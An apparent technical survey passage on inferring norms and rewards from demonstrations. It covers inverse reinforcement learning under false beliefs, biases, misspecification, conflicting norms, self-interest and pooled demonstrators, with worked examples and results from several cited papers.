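Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and compares two explanations, that she has no norm and that she strictly obeys G ¬sideDoor ("never use the side door"). Without a norm, she would choose the main exit on only 4.7% of evenings, so each evening she does so multiplies the odds of the norm by about 21. If the learner initially gives the norm a probability of one in a thousand, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour after three such evenings and about 4,000 to 1 after five.

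If she were distracted, more data would correct the learner's mistake, because she would use the side door on most other evenings. But a false belief leads her to the same choice every time, so more data makes the learner surer of the wrong norm.

The learner does better if it also considers that she may think the door is locked. Suppose it gives this belief an initial probability of 1%. She would use the main exit every evening under either the belief or the norm, so observing more evenings doesn't change their relative odds. The probability of the norm rises from 0.1% to about 9% and stays there.

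Other systematic errors cause the same problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but a learner that treats all errors as random noise cannot rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

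A change in circumstances can help a learner tell a norm from a false belief. If a colleague props the side door open one evening and the worker walks through, she has no blanket norm against using it. But she might still have the norm "use the side door only when it is open", or G(sideDoor → doorOpen). A learner that assumes the worker is well informed can keep adding exceptions like this one.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

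In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem is general. They divide a demonstrator into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the demonstrator's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

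They first assume that the learner has perfect knowledge of the world and of what the demonstrator would do in every state. Further observation then adds nothing, even if the learner watches for longer patterns, because a state can include the whole history.

Every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. If the worker's planner ignores what she wants, she might want nothing more than to walk through the side door. Whatever policy the learner adopts to help her, there is some reward for which its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) is at least half the largest regret possible.

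The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object's description. They list three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
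| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

All three are nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation of her behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

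The last step concerns the pair that the learner is supposed to find. For any planner $p$, define a perverse planner $-p$ that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A perfect planner with one reward therefore acts exactly like a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward. Describing the second planner and its reward takes at most a few more symbols than describing the first, and sometimes takes fewer.

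A difference in beliefs can also make opposite rewards lead to the same action, without any perversity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and both lead her to call. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which reward she has, though her reasoning would reveal it.

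One weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negation, have short programs. Even then, their result allows a small difference in length. If every extra bit halves the prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. But nothing guarantees that the intended pair is the shorter one, and no behaviour could change those odds.

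They also argue, but don't prove, that the intended pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because a pair matching human judgement would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This makes the claim plausible, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

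### Whether a formula language helps

The argument carries over to norms if the planner takes a formula instead of a reward. For any policy, some planner produces that policy whatever the formula, so every formula is compatible with every policy. Let $-p$ be the opposite of planner $p$, with $-p(\varphi) = p(\neg\varphi)$. Then $-p(\neg\varphi) = p(\varphi)$, provided that the planner treats logically equivalent formulas alike. The worker may be a competent follower of "never use the side door", or she may be trying to follow "use the side door sooner or later" and doing the opposite of what it requires. A preference for short formulas would favour the second explanation, because F sideDoor has two symbols and G ¬sideDoor has three.

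Could a narrower language exclude it? Kasenberg and Scheutz considered only formulas that begin with G, which eliminates F sideDoor. However, their violation cost allows another perverse reading, G sideDoor ("always be at the side door"). Every step breaks exactly one of the two rules, so for any trajectory $\tau$

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\mathsf{G}\,\text{sideDoor}}(\tau) + \mathrm{Viol}_{\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{sideDoor}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

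Someone who breaks the first rule as much as possible behaves exactly like someone who keeps the second, and the first is again a symbol shorter. Their method avoids this mistake only because it assumes that demonstrators try to keep violation costs low. The maximum-entropy method assumes, for the same reason, that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Neither of these assumptions about people follows from the logic.

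A designer could go further and leave the proposition "sideDoor" out of the language. The learner could then never infer the false norm, but it also could not learn a real one in a building where the side door sets off an alarm. The designer would have decided in advance which habits can be norms. A restricted language leaves fewer candidate norms, but the learner still needs a model of how the demonstrator would act under each one.

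Assuming that people are fairly competent is also not enough. That assumption rules out perverse planners, but not the office worker, who competently finds the shortest route that she thinks is open.

### Building in a known bias

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, because they judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few modest ones will be enough to make the task possible. But people can agree and still be wrong. For example, colleagues who all know that the side door opens may all misjudge the worker.

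One approach is to model particular biases. Evans and colleagues built a learner that jointly infers what an agent wants, what it believes and how it discounts the future. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. On day 30, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

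A naive agent does not foresee such reversals, while a sophisticated agent does. In a small simulated town, a naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when it passes a doughnut shop. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The constraint-inference methods in the previous section could wrongly infer from this detour that walking down the doughnut shop's street is forbidden.

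In one test, the agent ate doughnuts in two episodes out of three and took the long way to the café in the other. The learner inferred a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people which the agent preferred, and 54% chose the café. They present this as agreement with the model, but 27 people against 23 is close to an even split.

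In another test, similar to the locked door, a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, and the agent may not have known. The agent could have been avoiding doughnuts, or could have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The learner did not rule out either explanation. People gave similar explanations, and the three that fitted best according to the model were also the three that people gave most often.

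For the office worker, such a learner would infer that either she has a norm and knows the door opens, or she has no norm and thinks it is locked. This is less satisfying than a single formula, but her behavior in the evenings doesn't support a more specific conclusion. The method can only account for errors that someone has thought to include. Shah and colleagues point out that if a learner explains the student's missed deadline by hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

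### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the reward that would make this network produce the observed behaviour. This requires the demonstrator to plan the same way in similar tasks, so that what the network learns in one task applies to another. That assumption isn't enough to identify the reward, because a planner that minimises the opposite reward would fit every task equally well.

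They therefore tested two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the goal in 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations and inferred it in the rest. In the other, it was given none of the goals but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The network started as an imitation of an optimal planner, and the learner then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in 14×14 grids. Six had no noise, including an optimal agent and an overconfident one that overestimated how likely its moves were to have their usual effect. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing the inferred reward.

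| Learner | Average over all twelve | Overconfident, no noise | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Learns the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
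| Exact planning, assumes near-optimality | 71.9% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without an assumption to link planner and reward, thousands of demonstrations were almost worthless.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner did not account for the overconfident agent's bias and still did best, probably because the agent usually ended up in the most rewarding place anyway. But the exact planner did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, and on average both methods that learned the bias did better. All these agents were simulated, and their biases were fairly mild.

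For the office worker, a fire drill could serve as a task with a known goal. If she runs past the side door to the main exit even then, she probably believes the side door is locked. This inference requires the learner to be right about her goal. If she takes the norm so seriously that she obeys it during drills, the learner will attribute her behaviour to a false belief and miss the norm. Unless the learner can ask her, it has to make an assumption about which rules people set aside in an emergency.

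### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A demonstrator's bias can help a learner infer the reward if the learner understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) altered a standard planning equation in several ways to simulate short-sightedness, optimism, overestimation of one's control over events and other biases, and measured how well a learner that correctly modelled the bias could infer the reward. In small random worlds, given enough data, all but one type of bias had at least one setting at which the demonstrator was more informative than a rational one.

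A biased demonstrator can reveal more about its aims than a rational one, because rational agents with different aims often behave alike. In one example, a grid has a hole near two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimistic agent underestimates the danger and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which reward is larger.

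The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever its reward was, so its behaviour provided only 0.004 nats of information about the reward. A driver that planned three steps ahead tried to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. Its behaviour provided 0.696 nats, about half of what the learner needed to identify the reward.

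The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward because it cannot see a large one further away. The learner then infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. A rough model was often enough, since a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

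Some biases are uninformative, even to a learner with the right model. The office worker's false belief would make her avoid the side door whether she liked it, disliked it or had a norm against using it, so her behavior does not help the learner tell these apart.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine this for learners with unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

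| The learner assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe | A wrong weight on randomness |

These results favour Boltzmann rationality over optimality. They also show that assuming the wrong β only changes the scale of the reward the learner infers. If the true β is twice what the learner assumes, the inferred reward is twice as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

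This reassurance doesn't extend to formulas, because a formula can't be scaled up or down. Skalse and Abate's results require some candidate to reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, and a short list of formulas may not contain one that does. Suppose the walker in the park has no norm and cares so little about distance (β = 0.05) that they go round the lawn on 45 mornings out of 100. A learner that assumes β = 1 would predict fewer than two such mornings without a norm. With a norm and a 5% slip rate, it would predict 95, which is also far off but makes the data about 2.5 million times more likely. A learner that could choose the reward freely would instead infer that distance hardly matters to the walker.

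None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. In the locked door example, the worker acts on one transition function and the learner assumes another. She thinks pushing the door won't let her out, so the value she places on leaving that way doesn't affect what she does. The learner's transition function correctly has the door opening, so the learner infers from her behaviour that she places a low value on leaving that way.

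Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that small errors in the discount factor or the transition function are not guaranteed to have small effects, although in 2022 they had expected that they would. Their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they put all policies in the same order, to 1, if the orders are opposite. If there is even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition function, no learner based on the usual models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

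The discount factor shows why. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma$, these additions cancel along every path and don't affect its choices. But if the added term uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent's is 0.98, each step leaves a remainder of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the true reward.

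The 2024 paper also shows that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose someone chooses between two routes and values the first 0.01 more than the second. With β = 1, Boltzmann rationality predicts that they will take the first route 50.25% of the time. If the preference were reversed, it would predict 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

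These are worst cases, so they don't show how often large errors occur. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator that is almost identical to the learner's model but leads the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. However, this demonstrator differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

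Their main theorem limits the error under stronger assumptions. If $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for those the learner infers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^*$ and the learner's model $\tilde\pi$, both for the true reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant $c$ must be positive and measures how sharply the probability of the demonstrator's choices depends on the reward parameters. In experiments with small grids and a Moon-landing game, including one with data from real people, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

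Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that the distance between parameters can be misleading. For example, a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Even so, the results on both sides indicate that inference is fragile wherever the demonstrator's behaviour hardly depends on what is being inferred. The office worker is an extreme case because her choices are equally likely whatever value she places on the side door, so no positive $c$ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

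Norms written as formulas avoid some of these problems. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the learner considers only certain rewards, and a list of formulas restricts the learner in this way. A yes-or-no test on runs of fixed length involves no discount factor, and a formula cannot include an arbitrarily large $\Phi$. If the list is finite and the score changes smoothly with the transition probabilities, a small enough error in those probabilities also cannot change which norm scores best, unless two norms are nearly tied. Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply directly, because it requires parameters that vary continuously.

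The locked-door example remains a problem for formulas because the worker's error is large and her behaviour fits the wrong norm perfectly. Recent methods could make the same mistake. Shehab and colleagues' algorithms from 2025 and 2026 assume that the demonstrator is optimal in the learner's model of the world, so they would treat her avoidance of the door as part of her reward. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method treats a more rewarding path that the demonstrator passed up as a probable violation. If its model of the world correctly predicted that the side door opens, it would infer that the door is forbidden.

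## Demonstrators with several motives

A demonstrator with several aims can act optimally and still break some of its own norms, as in the fire hydrant example. To interpret such behaviour, a learner has to consider several aims at once and work out how the demonstrator weighs them. The aims may be several norms, or norms alongside self-interest. They may also belong to different people whose demonstrations are combined in one dataset.

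### Several norms in one agent

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, assume that the learner already has a list of the demonstrator's possible norms and needs only their relative importance. Each norm $\varphi_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its violation costs:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{w}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau)$$

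The agent can skip a step for norm $i$, at a penalty of $w_i$, while still counting that step for the other norms. An optimal agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

The learner works backwards from the demonstrations to the weights. It first builds an observed policy $\pi^o$, which picks uniformly among all the actions that the demonstrator ever took in a state, as in the 2017 method. It compares this with a Boltzmann policy that favours actions with a low weighted cost:

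$$\pi_w(s,a) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_i(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is a product state and $\mathrm{Viol}_i(s,a)$ is the expected violation of norm $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves optimally for the weights $w$. The learner looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^o}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, D\big(\pi^o(s_t,\cdot)\,\|\,\pi_w(s_t,\cdot)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. States that the demonstrator never visited add nothing to the sum. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, since multiplying them all by the same number would not change the optimal behaviour. The learner adjusts them in small steps. If the demonstrator's actions lead to fewer violations of a norm than the current weights predict, that norm gains weight relative to the others.

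Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in a 3×3 grid. The agent started in the bottom-left cell and had two norms: always be in the "good" top-left cell, and never be in the "bad" cell between it and the start. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in one of the other three directions. The learner saw ten episodes of ten steps and also had to consider two distractor norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

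| What the demonstrator did | True weights: seek good, avoid bad | Recovered: seek good | Avoid bad | Avoid good | Seek bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight up, through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668 | 0.332 | 0 | 0 |
| Went through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324 | 0.673 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Went round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082 | 0.898 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Stayed away from both cells | 0.06, 0.94 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.066 | 0 |

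In the first three rows, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even though they were inaccurate. In the first row, the learner gave reaching the good cell twice the weight of avoiding the bad one, when the true weights were equal. These demonstrations could not have corrected the error, because the agent takes the same route whenever the weight on avoiding the bad cell is less than about 1.82 times the weight on reaching the good one.

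The error would change the agent's choice in a different conflict. Suppose the agent could gain two steps in the good cell by spending three in the bad one. Ignoring discounting, an agent with the true weights would refuse, because it would lose 1.5 and gain only 1.0. With the recovered weights it would accept, because it would lose 0.996 and gain 1.336. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights.

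The error in the last row is worse. The demonstrator weakly wanted to be in the good cell, but the learner inferred a norm against being there. The demonstrator stayed away because the bad cell was next to it. An agent waiting in the good cell slips down into the bad one about once every 15 steps and stays there for slightly more than one step on average. It spends about one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one, which agrees with the published threshold. If avoiding the bad cell matters more than 14 times as much as being in the good one, the trip isn't worth making.

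Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their value of $\beta$ was too low, and they found that higher values gave better results but took longer to converge. A higher value might correct the sign of the weight on the good cell, but we still could not tell how large the weight is. The agent stays away from the cell at any weight from zero up to about 0.067, and it would also stay away if it mildly disliked the cell. Similarly, if someone avoids a neighbour's house because they are terrified of the dog, we can't tell from their behaviour how much they would like to visit.

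All these demonstrations were optimal. They came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner, which minimised the weighted cost, so neither bad planning nor false beliefs can explain the wrong norm.

Mistakes would also distort the inferred ratio, because the observed policy still doesn't reflect how often the demonstrator took each action. Suppose a demonstrator who normally goes through the centre accidentally goes straight up from the starting cell once. The observed policy then gives the two routes equal probability. The weights that best fit this policy make both routes equally good, so the inferred ratio moves towards 1.82, whatever the true ratio is.

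The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical for real systems.

### Self-interest beside norms

People usually follow norms while pursuing their own goals. Someone who wants apples but leaves the neighbour's tree alone is giving something up, and a learner can treat that sacrifice as evidence of a norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) studies this in a Markov game, an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward.

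The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents strip an area bare or let the river get dirty. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not entering a cell with apples on someone else's land. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as requiring an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each agent maximises its own reward minus a penalty for breaking the norms it believes in.

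The learner assumes that all the other agents plan sensibly, know for certain which norms hold, and obey them. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this may be false, but it spares the learner from having to infer what each agent believes about the norms. When another agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ after history $h$, the learner updates its belief in each candidate norm $\nu$:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

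Here $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to an agent that receives its usual rewards and a penalty for breaking $\nu$. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible set of norms, and 68 candidates form $2^{68}$ sets. Oldenburg and Tan therefore update each norm separately, as if it were the only one.

Suppose an agent passes an apple on a neighbour's land. In this example, with invented figures, taking the apple is worth 2 more than walking on, but breaking a norm against taking it subtracts 5. The agent would walk on 11.9% of the time without the norm and 95.3% of the time with it. Each time a learner sees an agent walk on, its odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 8. A learner that initially gives the norm a 5% probability reaches 96% after seeing this three times.

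In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions. A norm counted as accepted once its probability reached 95%. By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true, which means it accepted roughly four true norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, the learner still accepted about nine false ones, so most of its mistakes did not depend on the number of true norms.

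Oldenburg and Tan found two main causes. First, the learner inferred rules that nobody had the chance to break, which they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Second, the learner accepted overlapping rules, such as versions of one norm with thresholds of 30% and 40%. One version would have explained the behaviour, but the learner updates each norm separately, so the success of one does not count against the other.

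The learner missed an obligation for the opposite reason. The farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 40%. It treated these failures as evidence that there was no obligation, although human obligations can still hold when they are hard to meet.

### When the others do not know or obey the norms

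The assumption that everyone knows and obeys the norms fails if, for example, some agents take the neighbour's apples whenever they like. With the figures above, each theft divides the odds of the norm by about 19, while each act of restraint multiplies them by 8. The learner will end up certain that the norm exists if thefts make up less than about 42% of the cases, and certain that it doesn't if they make up more. It cannot conclude that two agents have the norm and a third does not, because it considers only norms that everyone shares.

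Errors shared by several demonstrators are more dangerous than a single demonstrator's errors, because the learner pools its observations. If three agents leave the neighbour's apples alone because they all wrongly believe the apples are sour, the learner counts each agent's restraint as separate evidence of a norm against taking them.

The demonstrators may also be learners. Oldenburg and Tan simulated a group of three agents with no established norms, each of which tried out norms in proportion to how probable it thought they were. Each agent wrongly assumed that the others already knew the norms, and took their behaviour as evidence of them. The group still converged on a shared set over time, because an agent that wrongly inferred a norm began to follow it, which gave the others evidence for it. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose, but a learner that arrived later and inferred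 them would still be right about what the group does.

Norms could also disappear in this way. In another experiment, experienced agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600, although a single learner had picked up most of them in 300. Each obligation applied to one role, so a novice had only one other agent to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, and often gave up an obligation halfway through. An observer who assumed that they were certain of the norms took a half-finished job as evidence against the obligation.

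### Adding a demonstrated norm to a known goal

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoids having to separate norm from self-interest by using demonstrations that leave self-interest out. The learner has a known goal, which is to spend time on a particular tile in a burning warehouse. Ten human demonstrations show only the norm, which is to pick up lost workers, and neglect the tile. The learner infers a second reward from them by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains one neural network to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour and turns its judgements into a reward. The learner then maximises

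$$\lambda\,(\text{norm reward}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{known reward})$$

plus a term that favours varied behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it rescued workers and also spent time on the tile.

The demonstrations contain no information about $\lambda$, because the demonstrators never had to choose between the workers and the tile. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) infers one reward for each expert, from demonstrations labelled with the expert's identity, and then gets the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of the learner's own trajectories. In a 6×6 grid with six people to rescue and a fire to put out, an agent trained with 25 comparisons rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A method that learned from 1,000 comparisons, without demonstrations or a known reward, rescued nearly as many people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. A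 program supplied both the demonstrations and the answers, so the test provides little evidence about how consistent real people would be.

In a second experiment, one expert helped people, another cleaned floors, and both avoided breaking vases. The simulated judge preferred whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both inferred rewards discouraged breaking them and no positive weighting of the two could reverse that. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious judges, provided that every inferred reward leads to safe behaviour. The same mechanism would also preserve a bad habit that all the experts shared.

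Both methods work only if the demonstrators set their own interests aside. If the people in the warehouse had also spent time on the tile, the inferred norm reward would have included some value for the tile, and the learner would have counted that value twice. Oldenburg and Tan's learner can handle self-interested demonstrators, but it needs accurate information about what they want and how well they plan.

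### Pooled demonstrators with different aims

Recordings of many people rarely include labels for what each person wanted. A common approach is to sort the trajectories into groups and infer a separate reward for each group. Kasenberg and Scheutz cite a 2011 algorithm by Babes and colleagues that alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and re-estimating each group's reward.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, add prohibitions that everyone shares. Their method, MOCI, assumes $K$ types of demonstrator. Type $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ of the pool and has its own reward $R_k$, and all types avoid the same set of forbidden states $C$. The probability of a trajectory that stays out of $C$ is

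$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C,R_k)}$$

with $Z$ defined as in Scobee and Sastry's model. The learner first calculates how probable it is that each trajectory came from each type. It then updates the shares and rewards, runs a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's for prohibitions that fit the whole pool, and repeats these steps.

The test world was a 6×6 grid with grass, rocks and forbidden water. The learner received ten trajectories from a demonstrator who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, without labels showing which demonstrator produced each. It correctly inferred that water was forbidden and that the demonstrators had opposite preferences. It also mistakenly classified as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither demonstrator had happened to visit.

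On a 5×5 grid, MOCI's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method. For yes-or-no prohibitions, this error is the share of cells classified wrongly, so it amounts to less than one cell against about six. Most of this advantage probably comes from learning rewards at all, since the older method takes a single reward as known. Allowing for different types seems to add little. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on mixed pools with the number of types set to one, its average error was 0.0267. With two types it was 0.0233, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. Two types also explained the trajectories slightly better, making a pool of 20 about twice as likely.

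MOCI needs someone to choose $K$ in advance, and it cannot represent a norm that people sometimes break. It also requires everyone to have the same prohibitions. If dog owners must stay off a lawn that others may cross, the pooled demonstrations include crossings, so the learner can't forbid the lawn to anyone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues for this situation. The method assigns each trajectory to the group most likely to have produced it, learns a separate constraint for each group, and repeats both steps until its imitations match the demonstrations.

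However, a learner that sorts people by their behaviour can infer norm-followers who don't exist. Suppose 100 people without a norm each walk through the park once, with $\beta = 0.1$, and 40 go round the lawn. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$ and can divide the walkers into two groups, its best explanation is that about 39% of them obey a norm against crossing. It could detect the error if it saw the same people on five mornings and knew who took each walk. The 39 supposed norm-followers should go round every time, but only about one of the 100 walkers would.

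Different aims help the learner when it knows what they are. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) had a simulated four-legged robot cross a maze to ten different goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts treated them as forbidden. The learner knew the reward for each task and had to find the walls by constraint inference. It inferred walls from one task that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible, because a single journey leaves most of the maze unvisited. It recovered the maze approximately when it learned from all ten tasks together. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work.

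Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the experts' actions in two simpler tests with one task each. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy was as safe as the noisy expert's and earned more reward. Their guarantee for a single task requires the expert to be safe, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal.

### Norms that depend on context

One person can look like several if the norm depends on something the learner doesn't observe. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a robot waiter at a party. On its way to the kitchen, the robot should go to any guest who wants a drink or a snack and keep clear of the others.

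Suppose a guest wants a drink half the time, and a waiter approaches exactly when the guest wants one. A learner that cannot observe what the guest wants sees the waiter approach half the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ is then zero, which describes a waiter with no preference either way. All the apparent noise comes from this missing information. If the learner does observe what the guest wants, 20 correct decisions are $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under the norm as under coin tosses.

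If the guest wants a drink 80% of the time, the learner is likely to infer, wrongly but with high confidence, that the norm is to approach the guest, and to treat the other 20% of cases as slips. A robot that followed this norm without the slips would disturb the guest every time the guest wanted to be left alone. More data would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

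Guo and colleagues deal with this by giving each norm its own reward function and learning when each one applies. If $s$ is the robot's position and $c$ the context, such as what each guest wants, the reward is

$$R(s,c) = \sum_k \alpha_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

A neural network outputs the activation scores $\alpha_k$, which add up to 1. The learner fits the network and the rewards together to make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

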